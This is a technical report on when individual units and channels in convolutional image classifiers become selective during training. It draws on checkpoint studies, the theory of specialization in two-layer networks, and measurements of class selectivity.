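# When Units and Channels Become Selective During the Training of Convolutional Networks

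## Units, checkpoints, and what sudden and gradual mean

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that people use mainly to classify images. It takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". It computes these scores using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random before training, so the scores are useless at first. After training, many of the network's internal parts respond to something a person can name, such as an edge at a certain angle, a texture, a wheel, or sometimes a single class. This report is about how these parts acquire their roles, and in particular whether each part does so in a short interval or over much of training.

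### From filters to units

The basic operation in these networks is a weighted sum over a small patch of the image. The network lays a small block of weights, called a filter, over the patch, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a small example with two input grids of numbers and a filter that has a 2×2 slice for each grid. The first output is (1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4) + (0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3) = 56. The filter then moves one position to produce the next output, and repeats this until it has covered the whole input.

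The grid of results from one filter is called a channel. A colour photograph enters the network as three channels (red, green and blue), and each filter in the first layer has a slice of weights for each. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all 64 as input. The network applies a simple nonlinear step between layers, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, each output of a stack of layers could be only a weighted sum of the stack's inputs.

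Several experiments in later sections use residual networks, or ResNets, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. A ResNet's first layer has 64 filters, each covering 7×7 pixels in three colour channels, so each filter has 147 weights. Deeper layers have more channels on coarser grids. In the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, the last block has 2,048 output channels on a 7×7 grid. The network averages each channel over the grid and passes the averages to a final layer that scores 1,000 classes.

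A residual network has a shortcut around every few layers. If x is the input to a block of layers and F(x) is what those layers compute, the block's output is y = F(x) + x. The addition is done channel by channel, so when input and output have the same shape, channel 40 of the output is channel 40 of the input plus channel 40 of F(x). The role of a single channel may therefore come partly from the previous block.

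A channel is a grid of numbers, so treating it as one neuron requires reducing the grid to a single number. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, average each channel over all positions after the ReLU; others take the maximum. "Unit" here means a channel reduced to one number, a definition chosen partly for convenience. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows any scalar function of the input to count as a unit, including a weighted combination of neurons. This broader definition is useful because training makes channels jointly useful, as the textbook section explains, so the network's edge detector may be a direction in the space of channels, spread across several of them. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, worked with directions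 for this reason, and extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. A study of single channels can miss such features entirely, but a channel is easy to find again later in training because its number does not change.

### Training and checkpoints

Training begins with small random weights. The randomness is necessary because two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical corrections at every step and remain copies of each other. The textbook's section *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch* describes random initialization as breaking the symmetry.

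The network then processes a small random batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures how wrong its scores are. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the training program moves all the weights a little the other way. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the update as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/n) · Σ ∇l(x, w(t)),

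where w(t) stands for the weights at step t, n is the number of images in the batch, the sum runs over those images, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

The learning rate usually falls during training, which affects what "settled" means. Fel and colleagues trained for 90 epochs and cut the rate tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80, so in the last ten epochs the same gradient moved a weight a thousandth as far as at the beginning. A unit that stops changing late in such a run may have reached a stable selectivity, or the learning rate may just be too low to change it much. Goyal and colleagues found that the network changes so quickly at the start of training that, with very large batches, they had to raise the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs.

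A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known training step. In a checkpoint study, researchers load a series of checkpoints, show each one the same images and record the units' responses. Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured every unit's class selectivity index at each epoch from 0 (the random network) to 90, using 50,000 images outside the training set. The index compares a unit's mean response to the class that activates it most with its mean response to the other classes.

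Within a single training run, channel 114 at epoch 5 and channel 114 at epoch 60 are the same unit, so one can plot its history. Channel 114 in a second network with a different random initialization has no particular relation to this one, so averaging their histories would be meaningless.

### Commitment and drift

Judging whether a unit's role changed suddenly requires a score for that role and a measure of how long the change took. The score could be the unit's selectivity or the strength of its response to one kind of texture. A workable measure of duration is the number of training steps the score takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total change.

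In this report, commitment is a lasting change in a unit's role whose width is short compared with the full training run. Drift is a change spread over much of training, with no short interval in which most of it happens. There is no natural threshold between them. A width of 2% of the run is clearly short and one of 50% is clearly not, but a study that finds an intermediate width, such as 15%, should probably just report the number.

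Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, have a formula that separates the ingredients. They studied language models, and followed the loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) through training. To each loss curve they fitted an S-shaped function:

loss(a) ≈ final level + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the training step, τ is the step at the centre of the change, Δ is the size of the change and λ is its sharpness. The change takes about 4.4/λ steps to go from 10% to 90% complete. The formula isn't specific to language, so one could also fit it to a channel's selectivity. Wang and colleagues also let Δ be negative, because predictions for some tokens got worse during training.

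A single S-curve has only one centre, though, so it cannot describe a unit that gains a role and then loses it. A channel that comes to respond to dogs within 200 steps and has stopped 20,000 steps later has changed abruptly twice, but it has not committed. Finding out whether a unit keeps its role requires a separate check that runs to the last checkpoint.

The distinction between sudden and gradual change matters partly because the theory of two-layer networks predicts a long plateau followed by abrupt specialization. If units became selective gradually, that would be a reason to doubt that the theory carries over to convolutional networks.

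### Why an average cannot settle it

Most published curves show the mean over a whole layer or a group of layers. Suppose a layer has 64 channels and training lasts 10,000 steps. Each channel goes from no role (score 0) to its final role (score 1) within 200 steps, and the switches start about 156 steps apart, spread evenly across training. At almost any moment one or two channels are switching, so the layer's mean score rises by about 0.01 every 100 steps throughout training and looks like a straight line on a plot.

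In a second layer, all 64 channels could improve slowly and together, each needing the full 10,000 steps. The mean for this layer would follow the same line as the mean for the first, so the means alone can't show that channels change suddenly in the first layer and gradually in the second.

The spread across channels does distinguish the two layers. At step 5,000 the first layer has about 31 channels near 1, about 31 near 0 and one or two in between, whereas the second has all 64 at 0.5. A histogram from a single checkpoint would be enough to show this. It also gives an estimate of the width of a switch, since the share of channels partway through one is roughly that width divided by the period over which the switches occur (200/10,000, or 2%). This works only if the units switch at different times and their scores before and after are known. The confidence bands that usually accompany a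 mean curve can't distinguish the layers, because they show how precisely the mean is known, and either layer could have a narrow band.

An abrupt change in a layer's mean score is more informative about individual channels than a gradual one. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the mean rises from near 0 to near 1 within 200 steps, nearly every channel's score must have risen during those steps.

Something like the 64-channel example occurs in real training. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. Different tokens dropped at different times, many early and progressively fewer later, and the average loss followed the smooth power-law curve familiar from such models. Channels in image classifiers may behave differently from tokens in language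 models, but the result shows that a smooth average doesn't make sudden changes in its components unlikely.

Psychologists had this argument much earlier, about animals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, cites William Estes's warning that a mean learning curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace the point back to the 1930s and recommend finding the moment when each animal reaches a fixed criterion, aligning the curves at that moment, and only then averaging them. Wang and colleagues did much the same with tokens and found that the drops had very similar shapes whether they came early or late. The method needs a control, because aligning noisy curves at the point where each rises most also aligns the noise, and the average will then show a small step even if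 every curve changed gradually.

The obvious alternative is to follow one unit at a time, much as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises choosing a metric for one capability and evaluating it at every checkpoint. But a single unit's score is itself an average over thousands of images and every position in each image. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found an equivalent problem with single training examples, since one example can depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their loss curves, which produced groups corresponding to digit positions. They also found a group for carrying a digit, but only when they split each example's loss according to the direction in which the weights were moving.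 A channel might likewise start responding to dogs' ears at step 2,000 and to fur at step 30,000. With enough such parts, its overall response to dogs would rise gradually even if it learned each part suddenly.

### What the spacing of checkpoints allows

Kaiming He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images in batches of 256. That makes 5,000 steps per epoch, so a 90-epoch run, like those of Ranadive and colleagues, takes about 450,000 steps. Suppose researchers save a checkpoint at the end of each epoch. One unit changes its role between steps 2,400 and 2,600 of an epoch, and another between steps 500 and 4,500. Both have the old role at one checkpoint and the new role at the next. The researchers therefore can't tell the 200-step change from the 4,000-step one, and can conclude only that each took less than 5,000 steps. If a unit is halfway through its change at a checkpoint,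 the limit rises to 10,000 steps.

A width of 4,000 steps is under 1% of 450,000 steps, and by that measure both units in the example would count as committed. But 4,000 steps is most of the first epoch. Epoch-end checkpoints are therefore good enough to detect a drift over tens of epochs, but they cannot show whether a change within the first epoch had the plateau and sudden escape that two-layer theory describes.

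A lot happens in the first epoch, at least in small networks. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) took measurements throughout the first 4,000 steps of training a ResNet-20 on the small images of CIFAR-10, where one epoch was 400 steps. Within the first ten steps, gradients were at their largest and a burst of weights changed sign. Gradients then shrank to a minimum at around step 200 and grew again to a stable level by step 500. By the end of the first epoch, accuracy was 55%, more than halfway to its final 91.5%. Checkpoints saved only at initialization and at the end of each epoch would have captured none of the stages in between. ImageNet training may not follow the same timetable, but its first epoch has more than twelve times as many steps.

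Moore and Kuchibhotla describe the same loss of detail in animal experiments, where researchers average performance over a session and miss an improvement that took place within it. Measuring more often reduces the problem, and for networks it is sensible to save checkpoints often at the start of training and less often later. Researchers who rely on other people's checkpoints cannot choose when they are saved. *IRIS* (2026), for example, uses the public checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a vision transformer (an image model with a different architecture), to investigate whether its units' selectivity for edge orientation changes gradually or within a limited window.

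Better statistics will not make up for missing checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a change in a curve f by finding the time t that maximizes [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)], where Δ is a time interval. This is the point of greatest acceleration. Δ cannot be shorter than the gap between checkpoints. The formula also returns a time for every curve, even a slow and slightly noisy one, so the result does not show that the change was sudden.

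### Weights, responses and labels

Even with a checkpoint at every step, two researchers could disagree about when a unit acquired its role, because they might be measuring different things, such as the unit's weights, its responses to images, or the label an observer gives it.

The weights are the most direct of these. One can compute how far a filter has moved from its random start, or how close it is to its final form, but distance is a poor guide to function. Frankle and colleagues trained pruned versions of ResNet-20 whose weights had their original random sizes but took their signs from a later step. With the signs from step 500, the network trained no better than it did from its original weights. With the signs from step 2,000, it trained distinctly better, although only 9% of the signs had changed between the two steps.

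A unit's response depends on its own filter and on all the layers before it. A tenth-layer unit may start responding to different images because its input channels have changed, even if its own weights have hardly changed. The ReLU can also turn a slow change into an abrupt one. If the weighted sum for pictures of wheels rises steadily from −1 to +1 over 50,000 training steps, the output stays at zero for the first 25,000 and then starts to rise.

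Labels are the most misleading, because a label is usually just the concept with the highest score. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), a system for following individual neurons through training, shows the images that activate a neuron most, along with the closest concept and a similarity score. Suppose a neuron's similarity to "stripes" falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.24 over 100,000 steps while its similarity to "zebra" rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.26. The label switches between two checkpoints, at about step 83,000, even though the neuron changed gradually. A neuron may also keep the label "dog" while its responses shift from heads to legs. A change of label is evidence of commitment only if the similarity scores behind it also changed within a short time.

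## Specialization in two-layer networks

Labels are a problem partly because nobody knows in advance which roles the units of an image classifier should take. Theorists avoid this problem by generating the training data with a second network, the teacher, whose fixed weights they choose. The network being trained, the student, receives random inputs and the teacher's output for each one. Theorists can then compare any student unit with any teacher unit at any training step and determine exactly when the student unit acquired its role.

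### The soft committee machine

Most of this theory concerns a very simple network, the soft committee machine. Its output is

σ = g(J₁·ξ) + g(J₂·ξ) + … + g(J_K·ξ),

where ξ is an input of N numbers, J_i is the weight vector of hidden unit i, and g is the nonlinear step. The weights from the hidden units to the output all stay at 1, like the votes of a committee whose members count equally, and the machine is "soft" because each unit gives a graded response instead of a yes or no. Training changes only the vectors J_i. Each unit responds once to the whole input, so there are no positions to average over as there are in a convolutional channel. The task is also simpler than classification, since the student only has to reproduce one number.

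The teacher has the same form, with M units and weight vectors B₁ to B_M. In the standard case these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so no teacher unit duplicates another. Each input consists of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The older papers use the S-shaped function g(x) = erf(x/√2), which runs from −1 to 1 and makes it possible to calculate the necessary averages exactly. In this report, sigmoidal units are units with an S-shaped function like this one.

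### From weights to overlaps

In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, showed how to follow this network through training without following its individual weights. They used two sets of overlaps:

R_in = J_i·B_n (student unit i with teacher unit n)

Q_ik = J_i·J_k (student unit i with student unit k)

On this scale, a teacher unit's overlap with itself is 1, so a student unit i that has copied teacher unit n has R_in = 1.

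The overlaps are sufficient because the inputs are random. The weighted sums x_i = J_i·ξ and y_n = B_n·ξ each add up many independent numbers, so together they follow a Gaussian distribution whose variances and covariances are the overlaps. Any average over inputs, including the student's expected error on new inputs, therefore depends only on the overlaps.

The training rule is ordinary gradient descent on one example at a time, with each example used once (online learning). For one example, the update is J_i → J_i + (η/N) δ_i ξ, where η is the learning rate and

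δ_i = g′(x_i) · [teacher output − student output].

Taking the inner product of both sides with B_n shows that R_in changes by (η/N) δ_i y_n. A single example thus moves an overlap by an amount of order 1/N. It takes about N examples to move it noticeably, and over that many examples the luck of the draw averages out. With time measured as α = (number of examples)/N, the result for large N is

dR_in/dα = η⟨δ_i y_n⟩

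dQ_ik/dα = η⟨δ_i x_k⟩ + η⟨δ_k x_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩,

where the angle brackets are averages over inputs. For two student and two teacher units this makes seven equations, however many weights the student has.

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that over any fixed stretch of α, the expected gap between the true overlaps and the solution of the equations shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The predicted error also agreed very well with single training runs of networks with 784 inputs. Their proof requires g to be bounded and smooth, which excludes the ReLU.

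### Two student units and two teacher units

The smallest interesting case has K = M = 2. At the start, the student's weights are small and random, and its overlaps with the teacher are close to zero. A student whose weights were all zero would have an error of 1/3.

The error then falls fast, because both student units turn towards the sum of the two teacher vectors. For K = 2, Saad and Solla's formulas show that the units reach a state where every student-teacher overlap is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, every student-student overlap is 1/3, and the error is about 0.012. Training has now removed more than 96% of the error, but neither unit has specialized, and both approximate the average of the two teacher units.

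This state is the symmetric plateau. Gradient descent cannot separate units that are exactly identical, and changing them all in the same way would not lower the error further. In a real run, random initialization makes the units slightly different. Student unit 1 might overlap slightly more with teacher unit 1 than with teacher unit 2, and student unit 2 the reverse. Let d be the difference between a student unit's overlap with the teacher unit it matches better and its overlap with the other one. Saad and Solla found that d grows at a rate proportional to its size, and therefore exponentially.

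Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, write the equations with a separate term for each unit's contribution to the output. At the plateau values for two units, the growth rate of d is the sum of three terms. The teacher's output contributes −0.18η and the student unit's own output −0.37η, which both work against the split. The other student unit contributes +0.62η. Once student unit 2 covers slightly more of teacher unit 2, student unit 1 has less error left to correct there and more at teacher unit 1. The total is only 0.066η because the terms nearly cancel, which helps explain why the plateau lasts so long. The same equations show that if both student units leaned towards the same teacher unit, training would push them back.

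After the split, each student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit rises to 1, its other overlap falls to 0, and the error falls to 0. Chance differences at the start determine which teacher unit each student unit matches.

In Saad and Solla's main worked example, the student and teacher each have three units and the learning rate is 0.1. Training passes through the same stages, with a plateau at an error of about 0.02. The student units are not exact copies of each other on the plateau, because each unit's weight vector keeps a random component in directions that don't affect the teacher's output. This component is larger at higher learning rates.

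### How long the plateau lasts

While d is small, it obeys dd/dt = g·d, where g is now the growth rate. (It has nothing to do with the activation function, for which the literature uses the same letter.) The solution is d(t) = d₀·e^(gt), where d₀ is the difference at the start of the plateau. If specialization becomes visible when d reaches some size d_c, then d_c = d₀·e^(gt), and solving for t gives the escape time

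t = (1/g) · ln(d_c/d₀).

With d₀ = 0.01 and d_c = 0.5, the logarithm is ln 50 ≈ 3.9, so the escape takes 3.9/g. For two sigmoidal units, Saad and Solla's formula for the time constant gives 1/g ≈ 15.2/η, so the escape time is about 59.5/η in units of α. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, this is roughly 595,000 examples. The result is approximate because growth is exponential only while d is small, and 0.5 is not small.

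The choice of 0.5 may look arbitrary, but the overlaps show that it is reasonable. If R + S (a student unit's two overlaps added together) keeps its plateau value and the student vectors stay in the plane of the teacher vectors, the other quantities follow from d:

| Difference d | Time since d = 0.01 | Cosine between the two student units | Error, relative to the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
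| 0.1 | 35/η | 0.97 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 59.5/η | 0.45 | 53% |

For more than half of the escape time, neither the error nor the similarity of the units changes visibly, although d grows tenfold. This matters for checkpoint studies because an ordinary image classifier has no teacher to compare with. Researchers can measure how similar its units are to each other, but this similarity changes late.

The plateau's length depends on the starting difference, d₀, only through its logarithm. Making d₀ ten times smaller adds 2.3/g to that length, whether d₀ goes from 0.01 to 0.001 or from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹². Halving the learning rate doubles the length. More units also lengthen the plateau, and for large K the time constant is about 2πK/η.

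The logarithm also determines how abrupt the transition looks. The visible part, from d = 0.1 to d = 0.5, takes 1.6/g regardless of where d started. With d₀ = 0.01, that is 41% of the whole escape time, so the transition looks gradual. Saad and Solla drew their initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹², and with a d₀ that small the visible part is only 6%. But two random vectors of N numbers typically have a cosine of order 1/√N, so an overlap of 10⁻¹² would be typical only for an input of about 10²⁴ numbers. The very long plateau in their plots is due in good part to this choice. Plateaus also occur at ordinary sizes, as Goldt and colleagues found with 784 inputs, but there is less reason to expect an extreme contrast between waiting and switching.

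### The other transition, in the number of examples

The same literature describes a second kind of specialization transition, which is easy to confuse with the first because papers often plot both against a quantity called α. In online learning, α counts the examples seen so far, so it measures training time. The second transition comes from equilibrium theory, where the student trains with some noise on a fixed set of P examples until its statistical properties stop changing. There, α measures the size of the training set, and each point on the curve describes the end state of a separate, very long training run.

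Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, made this calculation for sigmoidal units. They assumed that training visits each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where E is the total training error and β is the inverse temperature, so a low β means noisy training. They worked in the limit of high temperature, which simplifies the mathematics but means the student needs many more examples to make up for the noise. They used α = βP/(NK), which is the number of examples per weight multiplied by β.

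For K = 2, the student units stay unspecialized when α is below about 23.7. Above this value, the specialization R − S rises from zero as the square root of the distance from the critical point. Physicists call such a transition continuous, or second order, and the usual example is a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms up. The value 23.7 is the number of examples per weight multiplied by β, though it is often quoted as the number of examples per weight alone.

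For K of 3 or more, the transition is discontinuous. With five units, a specialized state first becomes possible at α ≈ 44.3 and becomes the favoured state at 46.6, where R and S already differ substantially. The unspecialized state remains locally stable up to about 62.8, so a student can stay stuck in it even though a better state exists. In large networks it survives up to α = 4πK, far beyond the transition at about 69. Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference from K = 2 to a symmetry of two-unit networks, in which exchanging R and S only renames the units. With three or more units, the exchange produces a different state.

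In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) repeated the high-temperature calculation for ReLU units and found a continuous transition for every K, at α ≈ 6.1 for two units, 6.2 for ten and 2π ≈ 6.28 for very many. They warn against reading the lower numbers as faster learning, because rescaling the activation function changes the α scale. Simulations with four units and 50 inputs agreed with the predicted difference between the two kinds of unit.

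They also found a second specialized state, in which a ReLU unit's weights point away from those of its teacher unit. Because max(0, x) = max(0, −x) + x, a reversed unit can reproduce the teacher unit's output if the remaining units together supply the missing x. In large networks, the reversed state has the same error as the ordinary one. A ReLU unit can evidently specialize in a feature by responding to its opposite, so a search for positive matches would miss it.

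The high-temperature limit is a long way from practical training, but the continuous transition doesn't depend on it. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, to treat any temperature when the number of units is large but still much smaller than the number of inputs. They obtained a critical training-set size of

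P/(NK) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

This time the left-hand side is the number of examples per weight. It falls from about 6.9 at β = 1 to about 0.57 when the noise vanishes, and the transition is continuous throughout.

A likely reason for the difference between activation functions comes from a related problem. In *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks*, Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024) studied how much a network can store when there is no teacher. The symmetry among the units again broke continuously for ReLU and discontinuously for erf. The important quantity was the average curvature of the activation function, which is zero for erf and every other odd function but positive for ReLU. Nonzero average curvature doesn't guarantee a continuous transition, though, because the transition stayed discontinuous when they added a small quadratic term to erf.

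These equilibrium results don't show how quickly units specialize during training. A continuous equilibrium transition means that a slightly larger training set leads to a slightly more specialized final state, but a student with plenty of examples could reach that state in 1% of its training or in 60%. For example, two sigmoidal units have a continuous equilibrium transition, yet in online training they sit on a plateau and then leave it exponentially. The ReLU results therefore don't show that ReLU units specialize gradually during training, and Afanah and Rosenow say explicitly that their calculation doesn't cover training trajectories.

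The two theories are still related, because the interchangeability of the units causes both the online plateau and the equilibrium transition. In *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik trained students with ten units by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set. At small learning rates, the errors on the plateaus matched those of the equilibrium states well. But they argue that the location of the transition should not carry over to gradient descent, and they could not find a rule connecting the learning rate to a temperature. Equilibrium theory therefore describes the plateaus fairly well, and a discontinuous transition suggests that a student may get stuck, but the time of escape has to be calculated from the training equations.

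### Students with too many units, and wide layers

In the cases so far, the student has as many units as the teacher. A convolutional layer probably has more channels than it needs, so the behaviour of students with more units than the teacher is more relevant to it.

How the surplus units behave depends on which weights are trained and how the output is scaled. When Goldt and colleagues trained only the first layer of a sigmoidal student, the extra units behaved as if they were learning from teacher units with zero weights, and only picked up noise. When they trained both layers, every unit contributed. With five student units and two teacher units, two student units specialized in one teacher unit and three in the other, and the output weights in each group adjusted so that their combined output matched that of a single teacher unit.

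Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, got a similar sharing of roles without training the second layer, by dividing the student's output by its number of units, K. With four student units and two teacher units, the student units left the plateau and settled in pairs, one pair to each teacher unit. The length of the plateau grew in proportion to K, largely because dividing the output by K also divides the effective learning rate by K. When Richert and colleagues raised the learning rate to compensate, the curves for different K coincided.

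When two student units share a teacher unit, their errors can offset each other, with one overlap slightly above 1 and the other slightly below. The gap between the overlaps shrinks only as 1/√α, so halving it takes four times as much training. A unit can therefore specialize abruptly and then adjust slowly for a long time, and measurements taken only late in training would show only the slow drift.

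Units specialize less clearly in ReLU students. Goldt and colleagues found that the units of over-sized ReLU students did not form clean groups, and that every student unit ended with some overlap with the teacher units. They attribute this to how easily one sum of ReLU units can be rewritten as another with a different number of units. A network may therefore compute a well-defined function without its units having well-defined roles.

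The classic equations assume few units and a very large input, but a ResNet's first layer has 64 filters of 147 weights each. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) analyses networks in which the number of units grows in proportion to the input size. The student's units first learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function collectively, while each student-teacher overlap remains tiny. Later, a sizeable fraction of the units align with particular teacher units, and this alignment then improves.

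Before specialization, the units of such a wide student have no individual roles, but they aren't near-copies of each other as in the two-unit case. Specialization also takes a long time to begin. Zhou and colleagues find that this time scales as k^r/(log k)^(r−2), where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials. r is 3 for erf and 4 for ReLU, so doubling the width of a ReLU network would multiply the time by somewhat less than 16.

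Width can even remove the equilibrium transition. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, found the usual ReLU transition near 2π for students both smaller and larger than the teacher when the teacher had far fewer units than inputs. When the teacher had a tenth or half as many units as inputs, the error fell smoothly as the training set grew, with no sharp transition. If a ResNet's first layer needed about as many features as it has filters, the ratio of units to inputs would be 0.44, well within this smooth range.

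### Four predictions for checkpoints

Two-layer theory makes four predictions that one could check with saved copies of a network. Real channels may not meet them, because convolutional networks have many layers, train on natural images instead of random inputs, and have no teacher network.

1. Early in training there is a plateau, on which the loss is almost constant and the units have no individual roles. In a narrow layer the units should also be similar to each other. In a wide layer they may differ, as long as none has settled on a particular feature.

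2. The transition is short compared with the plateau before it. How short depends on the initial asymmetry, and if that is a few percent, the visible change could take up a large part of the wait. A modest step would therefore be compatible with the theory, but a change that starts immediately and continues for tens of epochs would not.

3. The units of a layer differentiate together or in a few steps. Saad and Solla found a simultaneous escape when all teacher units were equally important, and a sequence of escapes, the most important first, when they were not. Channels that switched one by one at an even rate throughout training would fit neither pattern.

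4. Units keep their roles afterwards. In a matching student with a low enough learning rate, small disturbances of the specialized state die away exponentially. Slow adjustment within a role is allowed, particularly where several units share one, but a channel that specialized in one feature and later moved to another would count against the theory.

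## Class selectivity: a rise in the first epoch, then a partial fall

An image classifier's training images have class labels, so researchers can measure at every checkpoint how much more strongly each unit responds to one class than to the rest, even without a teacher network to compare the units with. The usual score is the class selectivity index. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, modelled it on indices that neuroscientists use for single cells.

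### The index and its blind spots

To compute the index, one averages a unit's response over all images of each class, which gives one mean response per class. If m_max is the largest of these means and m_rest is the average of the others, the index is

SI = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest).

A unit with a mean response of 0.9 to the class that activates it most and 0.3 to the other classes scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Responses after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. Doubling all of a unit's responses leaves its score unchanged.

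A high score doesn't always mean that a unit responds to only one class, though. The table gives the index for some made-up units in a network with 1,000 classes.

| Unit | m_max | m_rest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| The same unit with every class mean 0.2 lower | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| The same unit with every class mean 0.3 higher | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Responds equally to 100 classes and to no others | 1 | 0.099 | 0.82 |
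| Responds to a random 2% of images, whatever their class | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The unit that responds to 100 classes scores 0.82 because it doesn't respond to the other 900, which lowers m_rest to 99/999. This case is realistic because more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A unit that responded equally to all of them would score about 0.8, even though its response wouldn't distinguish a beagle from a poodle.

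Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, use an index that treats such a unit differently. They take the N images that activate a unit most and find the smallest number of classes, M, that accounts for a fixed share of the activation. Their score is (N − M)/(N − 1). If a unit's top 100 images came from 100 different classes and all 100 were needed to reach that share, the unit would score 0. The index does not use the unit's responses to other images.

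The second and third rows matter most for measurements over time. Many convolutional networks have a trainable offset for each channel, and changing this offset moves all the class means in the same direction. So the unit's index can rise from 0.50 to 0.75, or fall to 0.33, while the gap between its highest class mean and the others stays at 0.6.

The unit in the last row has no class preference. With 50 test images per class, it responds to one image of a typical class, but among 1,000 classes there will usually be one with five such images, and the index picks out that class. This is an extreme case, as *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2021) found that most units in its networks were active for at least 80% of images. Chance still raises the score of a less sparse unit. If its responses have a standard deviation across images of half their mean, it would score about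 0.1 with no class preference.

Among other measures, Leavitt and Morcos tried d′ (d-prime), which divides the same difference, m_max − m_rest, by the spread of the responses, so adding a constant to every response doesn't change it. Across the units of trained networks, d′ and the index had rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank units within a finished network. It is less certain that a change in the index between two checkpoints reflects a change in how well the units separate classes.

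### Trained networks hardly need selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective units are more important to a classifier by setting one unit's output to zero at a time (ablation) and measuring how much the test loss rose. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

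Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a standard step that rescales each channel during training, made individual channels less selective but increased the information each carried about the classes. Networks with batch normalization were also more robust to the loss of many channels. They concluded that class selectivity might even be harmful, but this conclusion doesn't extend to selectivity for features such as textures, which they didn't measure.

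Single-unit ablation can make redundant channels look unimportant. If five channels do the same job, removing any one of them does little harm. The review *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the single-unit results but also removed units cumulatively, and the cumulative test suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units while it was learning, because it removes them from a network that has already trained with them.

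Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity index),

where the mean runs first over the units in a layer and then over layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. This term is the selectivity regularizer, and |α| is its strength.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet (small images in 200 classes), setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, and accuracy was about the same as without the regularizer. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by 95% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy much more, to about 25% in the ResNet-18 at α = +5.

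Training could have reduced the penalty by moving selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation of its channels that gave the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The regularizer had evidently removed selectivity from most of the network instead of just moving it.

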